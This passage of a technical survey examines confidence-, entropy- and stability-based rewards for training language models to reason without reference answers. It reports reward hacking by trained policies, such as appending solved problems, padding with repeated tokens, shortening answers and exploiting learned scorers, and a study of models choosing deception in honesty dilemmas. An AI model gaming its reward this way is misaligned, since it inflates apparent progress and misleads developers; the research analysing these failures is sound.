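Models trained with self-certainty as the reward did slightly worse in mathematics than models trained on reference answers, but clearly better on code. They tended to reason before writing code. In a printed example, the model trained on reference answers returned the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE" unchanged, so part of the difference on code may come from how well the models follow instructions.

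These gains came with several conditions:

- *The scorer must change with the policy.* When the original model's confidence supplied the reward, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy scored its own responses.
- *The policy must stay near its starting point.* Without a KL penalty, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 8.1%, below the untrained model's. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.
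- *Updates must be small.* On Qwen2.5-7B, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ led to a brief rise and then a decline, while 1 × 10⁻⁶ was stable.
- *The model must already know enough.* Llama 3.2 3B in its base version, which has had no training in following instructions, started near zero and stayed there.

The first condition is the reverse of what Shafayat and colleagues found for votes, where labels from the original model made training more stable. A plausible reason is that a stored label is a single answer, so extra text cannot change whether a response matches it. Extra text can change the score a stored scorer gives, so training can push the policy toward text that the scorer overrates.

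The runs were also short. The 3-billion-parameter model had 58 updates, far fewer than Shafayat and colleagues' voting runs on DAPO took to peak.

### The starting model and the length of its responses

Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, compared rewards across models of different ability. They also tested a length penalty that contains no information about confidence, −T/T_max, where T_max is the longest response allowed. The table gives average accuracy over all questions in six mathematics benchmarks.

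| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.7% | 41.0% | 24.9% |
| Reference answers | 51.0% | 62.6% | 26.4% |
| Summed entropy | 52.2% | 60.7% | collapsed |
| Average entropy | 51.2% | 55.7% | collapsed |
| Length penalty | 52.7% | 63.1% | collapsed |

On both Qwen3 models, the length penalty beat every entropy reward and even rewards based on reference answers. Summed entropy, which also penalises length, beat average entropy, which does not. Much of the apparent benefit of rewarding confidence may therefore come from shorter responses. The larger Qwen3 model also scored lower than the smaller one before training, so something other than mathematical ability was probably limiting its score. If its responses were reaching the length limit before they gave an answer, any reward that favoured shorter responses would have helped.

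A version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved modestly, though less than with reference answers. The ordinary version got worse from the start of training under every unsupervised reward. Zhang, Cheng and Chu conclude that the method needs a model that already reasons well. But Prabhudesai and colleagues had raised the ordinary version's accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 54.8%. Either of two differences could explain the disagreement. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a small KL penalty and trained on the test questions, while Zhang, Cheng and Chu used no penalty and trained on DAPO.

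All the unsupervised runs eventually collapsed, so the Qwen3 figures come from stopping each run at its best accuracy on a validation set. Choosing where to stop this way requires some questions with known answers.

Qwen models can also improve for reasons unrelated to confidence. *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, a post by Wang from a university laboratory, reports that raising entropy, with no reward for answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4% on MATH-500. If raising and lowering entropy can both help, a gain on such a model is poor evidence that low entropy indicates good reasoning.

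### Short answers and repeated text

The formula that combines the token scores also determines how a policy can raise its reward without reasoning better. If the formula multiplies token probabilities, the policy can write shorter text, because a probability is never more than 1 and each additional token lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. For example, five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each score 0.33, which is higher than the 0.12 for twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, despite the lower probability of each token.

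An average has the opposite weakness, because the policy can lower it by adding predictable tokens. If twenty tokens have an entropy of 0.5 nats each and the policy adds eighty repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each, the average falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. Such tokens are easy to produce, because a model that has written the same phrase several times is almost certain of what comes next. In the same example, the sum would rise from 10 to 10.8 nats, so rewarding a low sum would favour leaving the padding out.

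He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, observed both failures. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards and tuned the settings separately for each.

| Reward | How it combines token scores | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Product | Responses became too short |
| Log-probability of the written tokens | Average | Repetitive text |
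| Negative token entropy | Average | Repetitive text |
| Self-certainty | Average | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Uses final answers only | Slow decline |

Zhao, Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. When the reward was the summed log-probability, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became shorter. When it was the average log-probability, Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses grew too long and training became unstable. With negative entropy as the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up writing the same character in reply to every prompt. It had often repeated itself before training, and the reward reinforced this.

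Correcting for length by averaging the log-probability replaces the bias towards short responses with repetition, as the comparison by He et al. shows. They still suggest that dividing by length would probably cure the bias, although the average is already divided by length.

Self-certainty is also an average, so padding can raise it, as the appended problems did in Intuitor's test with a fixed scorer. He et al. attribute its slower decline to a weaker push towards the single most likely token. The coin-toss example fits this explanation, since a distribution split between two tokens can still have high self-certainty. He et al. also argue that all these rewards strengthen the answers a model already favours.

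If a reward adds up a positive score for each token, every extra token increases it, which directly rewards longer responses. Zhang, Cheng and Chu tested this deliberately by summing Σᵥ pₜ(v)², which is larger when the next-token distribution is more concentrated, over the response. Both Qwen3 models collapsed from the start.

### Why sound reasoning can have high entropy

A reward for low entropy can penalize a model for choosing between valid methods. For example, a quadratic equation can be solved by factoring, by completing the square or with the general formula. If a model considers the three equally good, the token that commits it to one has an entropy of at least log 3, or 1.10 nats, even though every option leads to a valid solution. Suppose a path of 100 tokens has three such choices and 97 routine tokens at 0.1 nats each. Its average entropy is 0.13 nats, while a path with only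 routine tokens averages 0.10. The reward ranks the second path higher even if it has committed to an approach that does not work.

Evidence from training is consistent with this. Zhang, Cheng and Chu grouped tokens by how their entropy changed during training. The low-entropy group contained tokens such as "+" and "by", the middle group "So" and "Therefore", and the high-entropy group "perhaps", "maybe" and "suppose". A penalty on entropy therefore falls most heavily on the words a model uses to propose something it has not yet checked.

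Prabhudesai and colleagues found that low entropy correlated with accuracy much more strongly near the end of a response than near the beginning. Models are normally uncertain while choosing an approach, but uncertainty about a result they have just derived is more likely to indicate an error. Entropy over the final answer's tokens alone was a poor predictor of accuracy, perhaps because a model is nearly always confident when copying a number it has already written.

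In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested whether a model's overall entropy indicates how well it reasons. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of reinforcement learning, all with ground-truth rewards. Neither high nor low entropy was reliably associated with high accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 3-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 rose from 48.6% to 61.0%. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at that size and ended with some of the lowest entropy. At the larger size, KL-Cov, which keeps more entropy, had the best average accuracy.

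A small case shows why the total is ambiguous. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four responses, two correct and two wrong. The entropy over complete responses is log 4, or 1.39 nats. Training then removes two of the four:

| Responses that remain | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct ones | 0.69 | 100% |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.69 | 50% |
| Both wrong ones | 0.69 | 0% |

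Yu, Li and Wu express this as an exact decomposition. If R records whether the answer is right, and p is the probability that it is,

H(Y) = H(R) + p × H(Y | right) + (1 − p) × H(Y | wrong)

Here Y is the complete response. A fall in H(Y) can come from any of the three terms. The term for right answers combines the variety of solution methods with the variety of ways to write out one method. Losing variety in how a method is written out does little harm.

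Token entropy carries some information about errors. Wrong responses had higher average token entropy than right ones for every method at both sizes. The difference remained when the researchers compared right and wrong responses to the same questions, as GRPO does, and it was statistically clear in 10 of 12 cases. But these models' training never rewarded low entropy, and the pattern may not hold once training does.

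Very low entropy also had a drawback that single-attempt accuracy does not measure. GTPO preserved the least variety in correct solution methods. The share of MATH-500 problems that the smaller model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 92.8% to 85.6%, even though its single-attempt accuracy rose. Each result comes from one training run in one model family, so the rankings of the methods are less certain than the general finding.

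### Entropy alongside reference answers

If a reference answer determines whether the policy gains or loses from a response, entropy can adjust by how much. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Know*, do this in a method called EGPO. For each response i in a group, they calculate uᵢ, the average negative log-probability of its tokens, as an estimate of uncertainty. The initial weight is

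wᵢ = (mean of u over the group) / uᵢ

The method limits this weight to between 0.8 and 2. It then raises any weight below 1 to 1 for right answers and lowers any weight above 1 to 1 for wrong answers. It multiplies the GRPO advantage by the resulting weight.

| Response | Uncertainty | Initial weight | Final weight | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.0 | +1 | +2.0 |
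| Right, hesitant | 0.3 | 0.67 | 1.0 | +1 | +1.0 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |

The policy gets the largest reward for a confident correct answer and no penalty for uncertainty on the way to a correct one. The penalty for a wrong answer is slightly smaller if the attempt was uncertain, but a wrong answer is never rewarded, however confident it is. When every response in a group is wrong, each gets an advantage of −1 before weighting, so the group still affects training.

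On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EGPO reached 84.6% on MATH-500, against 80.8% for GRPO, and 33.3% on AIME 2024, against 26.3%. The protection for hesitant right answers seems to matter, because applying the same limits to right and wrong answers cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.4% to 66.0%. In the main results, the full method scored 74.0% on that model and test, so differences of two or three points are within the experiment's own variation.

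Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's right answers had higher average entropy than its wrong ones, the reverse of what a confidence reward assumes. After EGPO, the averages were 0.080 for right answers and 0.129 for wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO also gave right answers the lower average, but with a much smaller gap. Training on reference answers can therefore make confidence more informative, whereas a confidence reward relies on whatever relation between confidence and correctness the model starts with.

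Zhao, Kang and colleagues averaged the advantages from self-certainty and from reference answers and got 63.2% on MATH-500, slightly below the 63.6% from reference answers alone. Using the two signals in turn worked better. One pass through the data with self-certainty followed by one with reference answers reached 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with reference answers. The researchers suggest that the first pass makes the model's reasoning more coherent, so that it is easier in the second pass to identify which reasoning paths to reinforce.

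## Stability of the reasoning path as a reward

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about each token. A stability score measures how much something changes, either along a reasoning path or when someone perturbs the path. The hope is that a conclusion, once reached, changes less when the reasoning behind it is sound.

"Boundary stability" has no settled definition. The boundary may be the end of a sentence, where researchers cut off the reasoning and ask the model for an answer. It may also be a decision boundary, which separates the hidden states (activations) that lead the model to one answer from those that lead it to another. Other methods use no boundary and measure the shape of the path these states follow from step to step.

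### Asking for the answer at every cut

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut a path after each sentence and make the model answer at once. This gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ comes before any reasoning. The number of changes is

switches = Σ from i = 0 to n − 1 of [Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁]

where the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. The series C, C, B, C, D, D, D has three switches. The move to B lasts only one sentence, so the researchers also use a smoothing rule that accepts a new answer only after it has held for k sentences in a row. With k = 2, the same series has one switch, from C to D.

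Brief flips were common, at about three per path on multiple-choice and numeric questions. But averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

A penalty on answer switches would give a perfect score to every path in which the answer never changed, whether the reasoning confirmed the answer or played no part in it. A policy could lower the penalty by committing to an answer before it reasons, but it would then lose the benefit of reasoning whenever its first guess was wrong. Datta and colleagues instead propose stopping the model once its answer has settled, which saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%.

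The number of switches also depends on where the cuts fall. Cutting the series above after every second sentence gives either C, B, D, D, which has two switches, or C, C, D, which has one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) looked for paths that reached a right answer partway and then lost it. It found 100 among 2,936 paths from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but that count depends on how often the model has to answer. A policy that wrote all its reasoning as one long sentence would face almost no checks.

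Researchers can learn more from cutting off a model's reasoning at different points when they have a reference answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can give the correct answer at a cut and, separately, whether it still gives that answer at every later cut. A stability score computed without a reference answer shows only that the answer has stopped changing.

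Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, let the model go on reasoning from each cut instead of forcing an answer. Their measure is

stability at a cut = share of N continuations that end in the path's own final answer

On competition mathematics, right answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, because models could become convinced of a wrong answer early.

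Many paths that led to correct answers were also unstable. The researchers divided correct paths on AIME 2024 into 20 pieces and called a path monotone if stability never fell by more than 10 points from one piece to the next. Depending on the model, only 15% to 45% of correct paths were monotone. With Qwen3-0.6B, 41% of correct paths included a fall of at least 30 points, often because the model had followed an approach that did not work. The measure also takes too much computation for routine training. With 128 continuations at each of 15 cuts, scoring a path takes about 960 times as many tokens as generating it.

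Results on honesty look more favourable. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. The researchers took reasoning paths that had reversed the model's initial choice, half from honest to deceptive and half the other way, and made the model choose again after every sentence. The model stuck with honest choices for longer stretches than deceptive ones, and it switched more often on paths that ended in deception.

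But the models already favoured the honest option about 80% of the time before any reasoning. The test may therefore show that answers drift towards a model's default, which here was honest. In a model that favoured deception by default, the same score might reward deception. Yuan and colleagues did not train a model on this score.

Of the methods already described, CoVo comes closest to training on this kind of stability, since it rewards settling on an answer early and keeping it. However, it barely beat an ordinary majority vote.

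### Disturbing the path

Another approach is to disturb the model and check whether its answer survives. Votes across rephrased questions do this by changing the question. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, change the path. Whenever the model writes "Wait", a program makes two copies of the path so far. It ends one copy with a neutral request to summarise and answer. It ends the other with a statement that the previous reasoning was wrong, followed by the opening of a corrected answer. The model completes each copy four times, in at most ten tokens. The score is

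score = α × overlap + (1 − α) × e^(−3 × |c₁ − c₂|)

where c₁ and c₂ are the model's average confidence in the two copies. To calculate the overlap, the program counts how often each answer appears in each copy, adds up the smaller counts and divides by the sum of the larger ones. The table uses α = 0.7.

| Answers, neutral copy | Answers, doubting copy | Average confidence | Overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
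| 12, 12, 12, 15 | 12, 12, 15, 15 | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0.95, 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 12, 12, 15, 15 | 12, 12, 15, 15 | 0.60, 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

If the score passes a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95, depending on the model, the program ends the reasoning and asks for the final answer. In the second row, it would do so even if the right answer were 15. In the third row, the model is evenly split between two answers, but it still gets a perfect score because the expression of doubt changed nothing.

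SABER cut reasoning tokens by 30.2% to 39.8% on three models, and overall accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The accuracy gains depend on tuning, because the researchers chose α separately for different models and datasets. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-8B scored 59.0% when it reasoned to the end, 61.5% with α = 0.3, and 58.4% with α = 0.7.

On average, paths on the same benchmark that led to right answers became more stable as they went on, while those that led to wrong answers stayed unstable. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that using overlap alone or confidence alone can stop the model on a stable wrong answer. They used the score only to decide when to stop, so their results do not show what a policy would do if training rewarded high scores.

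Distance from a decision boundary explains why a firmly held error passes such a test. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by calculating w · h + b, where h is its hidden state and w and b are fixed weights. It gives one answer if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. At the boundary the result is zero, and each answer has probability 0.5. The distance from h to the boundary is

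distance = |w · h + b| / ‖w‖

A disturbance that moves h by less than this distance cannot change the answer. The absolute value removes the sign, which determines the model's answer. A disturbance smaller than 3 therefore cannot change a wrong answer at distance 3, but it may change a right answer at distance 0.5. Real models have more complicated boundaries, but distance from them still does not depend on which answer is true.

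Yuan and colleagues similarly tested the region around honest and deceptive answers. They took the hidden states at the end of two reasoning paths with the same recommendation, moved gradually between them, and checked whether the recommendation kept a probability above 0.5. With Gemma 3 12B, the probability stayed above 0.5 for all 192 honest pairs and for 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. With Qwen3-4B, honest and deceptive pairs did not differ until the researchers added noise, and then only slightly. Rephrasing the dilemma, sampling again and adding noise to the activations also reversed deceptive choices more often than honest ones.

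Models can also be easily argued out of correct answers. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with arguments against answers they had got right. The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%. Rewarding a model for keeping its answer should reduce these losses, but it would equally discourage the model from giving up a wrong answer when someone points out the error.

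### The shape of the path in StaRPO

StaRPO needs no extra answers, and researchers have tested it as a training reward. Zhang, Mo and colleagues divide a response into K steps and average the hidden states of the tokens in each one. Each step k then becomes a point hₖ in a space with many dimensions, and the movement into it is Δhₖ = hₖ − hₖ₋₁. Two scores describe the route:

autocorrelation = average of cos(Δhₖ, Δhₖ₋₁) over successive movements
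path efficiency = ‖h_K − h₁‖ / Σₖ ‖hₖ − hₖ₋₁‖

The cosine is 1 when two movements have the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they have opposite directions. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled. The printed formula for autocorrelation divides by K − 1, but K points give only K − 2 cosines, so the scores below divide by K − 2.

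| Path | Points | Autocorrelation | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) | 1 | 1 |
| Right-angle turn | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Tries, backtracks, corrects itself | (0,0), (1,0), (0,0), (0,1) | −0.5 | 0.33 |

The last path reverses once (−1) and then turns at a right angle (0), which averages −0.5. It travels a distance of 3 and ends 1 away from its start. Neither formula measures whether the steps are true, so a straight path gets the highest score even if every step is false. A response with only two steps always has a path efficiency of 1, because it has only one movement. A policy could exploit this by putting its reasoning into fewer, longer steps.

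Both scores enter the reward as bonuses:

R = T + λ₁ × autocorrelation + λ₂ × path efficiency

Suppose the three paths all reach the right answer and the two weights are equal. GRPO then gives them advantages of +1.30, −0.16 and −1.14, however small the weights are. The update makes the self-correcting path less likely even though its answer is right. If both weights exceed about 0.46, a wrong answer reached in a straight line gets a higher reward than a right answer reached by backtracking.

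Correct reasoning on hard problems usually includes some backtracking. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found backtracking, by one of its definitions, in 93.0% to 95.8% of correct paths on AIME 2024 and in more than 99% of incorrect ones. The timing of the backtracking was more informative. In the final part of the path, correct paths were in a revision-heavy state less than 2% of the time, compared with nearly 10% for incorrect paths. StaRPO's formulas give a late reversal no more weight than an early one.

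Zhang, Mo and colleagues also define ranges of abnormal values, which would change how the three paths rank. They treat autocorrelation as abnormal in the lowest 15.87% of observed values and also in the highest 15.87%, because very high values can indicate repetition. Path efficiency is abnormal only in the lowest 15.87%. For training, they set the initial ranges from the first 100 paths on each benchmark. The straight line would normally count as abnormal because it has the highest possible autocorrelation. The backtracking path would count as abnormal only if scores as low as its own were rare among those 100 paths, and they are less likely to be rare on problems where most paths backtrack.

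However, the reward equations use the raw scores and do not show how an abnormal value changes the reward. As printed, they always favour the straight line.

### What the StaRPO experiments found

To check whether abnormal values indicate bad reasoning, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model answered each puzzle in eight steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled the answers for three faults: drifting from the goal, skipping a necessary step, and repeating steps.

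Abnormal values of both scores were significantly associated with leaps, but low autocorrelation had no significant association with repetition, and low path efficiency was associated with drift in only one of two statistical tests. Significance also does not show how many sound paths would receive abnormal scores.

The labels matter because raters often disagree about whether an error that the model later repairs should count. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement between raters. Of the 24 paths the study examined that contained an error but reached the right answer, only two lacked a valid argument for that answer. Counting every abandoned attempt as an error would make a penalty on backtracking look better justified than it is.

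The training experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. "Process accuracy" is the share of paths with no detected logical error. The paper does not name the judge that detected these errors.

| Model and test | Right answers: GRPO | Right answers: StaRPO | Process accuracy: GRPO | Process accuracy: StaRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 73.9% | 79.7% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
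| 1.5B, MATH | 53.6% | 56.3% | 49.6% | 56.1% |
| 1.5B, GPQA | 26.8% | 35.4% | 23.2% | 34.8% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.3% | 91.7% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| 7B, MATH | 74.2% | 77.5% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| 7B, GPQA | 35.9% | 38.4% | 33.3% | 37.9% |

StaRPO improved both measures on every test in the table and narrowed the gap between them. With the smaller model on MATH, the gap fell from 4.0 points to 0.2, which suggests that fewer right answers came with faulty reasoning. Removing either score lowered both measures, and removing autocorrelation lowered process accuracy substantially.

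The gain in correct answers may not require a stability score. With the smaller model, CPPO, a version of GRPO that discards responses with small advantages, averaged 44.9% over these three tests and AIME 2024, while StaRPO averaged 45.3%. The difference in process accuracy was larger (41.1% for CPPO and 44.9% for StaRPO), so the main evidence for StaRPO is the measure whose judge is unknown.

Training lasted only two rounds, with the reward for right answers kept throughout and a KL penalty holding the policy near its starting point. The experiment shows that these scores can usefully supplement a reward based on reference answers in a short run. It does not test whether they would keep tracking good reasoning in a longer run or without reference answers.

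### Geometry across layers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, give a reason to doubt that a simple geometric formula will work on every kind of task. They tracked the model's hidden state from one layer to the next and tried several formulas for telling right answers from wrong ones, including the size of each movement, the total distance travelled and the same cosine that StaRPO uses. Some worked on some datasets, but none consistently matched the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. This does not refute StaRPO, which measures movement between reasoning steps rather than layers.

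They then trained a small neural network on the movements, with labels for right and wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on one set of science questions averaged 79.3% on eight other datasets, compared with 70.5% for an ordinary probe of one middle layer. More than half of that lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without it, the averages are 76.8% and 72.6%. A classifier trained on those yes-or-no questions averaged only 53.0% on the other datasets.

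Damirchi and colleagues tested their classifier only as a detector, on answer options supplied with each question. They leave testing it on reasoning that a model generates itself for future work. If used as a training reward, the classifier would be another learned scorer, and a policy could learn to exploit its errors.

### A score that combines agreement and stability

Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose to combine several weak signals. Their score, RAFS, is meant to catch right answers with invalid reasoning in mathematics, without using reference answers. It has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

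- *step validity*, from a checker that reads each step
- *support*, which depends on whether the reasoning implies the answer and whether changing an important step changes it
- *consensus* among the final answers of 16 samples
- *reasoning stability*, which is how similar the arguments are among the samples that give the most common answer

Consensus is 1 minus the ratio of the answers' entropy to its maximum. If 12 samples give one answer and 4 give another, consensus is only 0.19. To measure reasoning stability, a program splits each argument into claims, pairs them in order, and uses a language model to judge whether the paired claims imply each other.

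The total is a weighted geometric mean:

RAFS = 100 × validity^w₁ × support^w₂ × consensus^w₃ × stability^w₄

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, three parts at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give a score of 52, while an ordinary average would give 70. If one part is zero, so is the total. High agreement therefore cannot make up for reasoning that the checker rejects.

Stable reasoning can still accompany a wrong answer if the checker shares the model's mistake. Shukla and colleagues warn that many samples may repeat the same misconception, and sixteen copies of one invalid argument would get a perfect stability score. The score also falls when samples reach the right answer by different valid methods.

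RAFS has no results yet, even as a detector. The paper fixes the hypotheses and methods for a future study. The paper's estimates suggest that RAFS would be hard to use in training. Scoring one solution would take 12 to 25 times as many tokens as writing it. RAFS also gives no score unless at least two of the test changes to the reasoning meet strict conditions. If RAFS tried three changes, each with a 55% chance of qualifying, about 43% of solutions would receive no score.

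The researchers suggest that RAFS could eventually guide training, and recommend regular checks against new kinds of test changes and fresh human labels to catch reward hacking. They also expect that a model familiar with the test could write long, redundant explanations that are hard to split into claims. RAFS would then often return no score, and a training procedure that treated a missing score as a pass would reward such explanations.

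## Why training on a model's own agreement or confidence first helps and then fails

Votes, confidence scores and most stability scores come from the model being trained. Rewarding them often raised accuracy at first, but longer training or a larger set of questions then often led to collapse. The early gains need explaining as well as the collapse, because a reward that only repeated the model's own opinions would not obviously improve it.

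### What repeated votes do to one question

He and colleagues begin with a single question and a majority-vote reward. Let p be the probability that the policy ends a response in the leading answer. Each update maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy, so a larger β means a smaller change. The best policy by this standard multiplies the probability of every response with the leading answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The leading answer's new probability is

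p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1 and the leading answer starts at 40%.

| Full updates | Leading answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

The formula contains no reference answer, so the leading answer gains at the same rate whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the leading answer is right, but falls to about 3.5% if it is wrong and the right answer started at 30%. This shift of probability toward answers the model already favours is called sharpening.

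He and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring p ever closer to 1 if the same answer stays in the lead throughout and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy. Real updates cover only part of that distance, so p rises more slowly than the table suggests. If every update were complete, each one would eventually multiply the gap between p and 1 by e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 when β is 1.

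The researchers checked both assumptions on four questions, using 1,024 responses for each vote. The leading answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to about 99% in 50 updates. Their other experiments used eight responses per vote by default. The first assumption is less secure there, because an answer that leads with a 15% share will often lose such a small vote by chance.

The theorem's penalty also applies to each change from the current policy, so nothing pulls the policy back toward the original model. If the penalty applied to distance from the original model instead, the best policy in the example would stop at 64%. But developers normally use a much smaller β. At 0.005, the value He and colleagues tried, the best policy gives the leading answer almost all the probability even with this penalty. In their experiment, the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 updates.

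In the limit, sharpening by votes on a single question makes the model give the leading answer more often, but the responses that end in that answer keep their original proportions relative to one another. If 30% of them contained valid reasoning at the start, 30% still do at the end, so the quality of the model's arguments for that answer doesn't change.

He and colleagues extend the result to confidence rewards in a proof sketch, which assumes that likelier responses earn higher rewards. This is true by definition when the reward is the probability of the whole response, but it can fail when the reward is for low average token entropy. Suppose a model starts with token A 80% of the time and token B 20% of the time. After A it chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, while after B it has only one option. The likeliest response, which starts with A, has probability 0.48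 and an average entropy of 0.59 nats. The response that starts with B has probability 0.2 and an average entropy of 0.25 nats, so the entropy reward favours it. He and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty does not fit the sketch either. The evidence of sharpening under these two rewards is mainly experimental.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, once with majority-vote rewards and once with rewards based on reference answers. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained with majority-vote rewards at first did as well as the other or better. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

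They tried to prevent this by tuning the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per question for each of five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, though some of the entropy and probability rewards led to repetition or very short answers rather than agreement. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates, or nearly four passes through the data.

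Sampling more responses made each vote more reliable but also made training collapse sooner. Training collapsed within 180 updates with 32 responses per question and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it lasted for a full pass through the data. This fits the theorem, since a less noisy vote picks the leading answer more consistently. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for longer than the larger Qwen3-4B. He et al. call collapse inevitable, but they tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics.

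One experiment tested whether training corrects errors or only strengthens existing preferences. The model was trained separately on each of 25 questions, with average log-probability as the reward, and then answered by always choosing the most likely next token. Training changed whether that answer was right on only 3 questions, from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

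Training on one question can still change the answer to another. The researchers trained the model separately on six questions for which the highest-rewarded response was mostly wrong. Each time, the model's answers to two other questions went from wrong to right. Those two questions were a favourable choice because they were the two that had improved when the model trained on them directly. The experiment does not show how common such transfer is.

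The number of training questions mattered more than most of the settings. He et al. drew sets of 32 to 16,384 questions from DAPO and trained on each set for 600 updates. Training was stable with 32 or 128 questions, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. When they repeated the runs with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 questions and always did with 512.

Training on a small set of questions did not cause collapse even when the labels were wrong. The researchers chose 32 questions on which the model's vote was almost always wrong and trained on those votes. The model settled on wrong answers to all of them, yet its accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose. They suggest that a model can memorise a few isolated answers without changing much else. After 600 updates, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that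 with 512. The model therefore changed less with the smaller set, but this does not explain why a larger set should drive all the answers toward the same one.

### Why more questions can make training less stable

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation based on the fact that all questions share the model's weights. The theory uses N questions that each have two possible answers, + and −. The model's preference on question i is a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds in favour of +:

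zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only question i. The bias v is shared by all questions, such as a general preference for one answer, and the coupling λ sets how strongly it affects each one. A logit of 0 gives + a probability of 50%, and a logit of 0.5 gives it 62%.

With three responses per vote, training pushes a question's logit on average by an amount proportional to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. The push is positive if + leads and negative if − leads, so each question moves toward its own leading answer. As the lead grows, the push becomes stronger until the logit is about 1.32 in either direction, which corresponds to 79% for the leading answer. Beyond that point it weakens, because the answer is already nearly settled.

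Suppose half the questions start with a logit of 0.5 and half with −0.5. Their pushes on the shared bias are +0.058 and −0.058, which cancel. If chance then raises every logit by 0.1, to 0.6 and −0.4, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.047. They average about +0.010, so training moves the shared bias further toward +. The bias keeps growing as long as most questions are undecided. If the logits are more than 1.32 from zero, a shift toward + instead weakens the pushes toward + and strengthens those toward −, so the bias shrinks.

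While the bias grows, each question is also settling on its own answer through uᵢ. That takes longer in a larger training set, because each question receives only 1/N of the training. The shared bias receives a push from every question in every batch, so its growth rate does not depend on N. More questions therefore give the bias more time to grow before the answers settle. Ding estimates that collapse begins at about

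N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial chance bias, a is the size of the questions' initial logits, and F* is the strongest possible push, 0.096.

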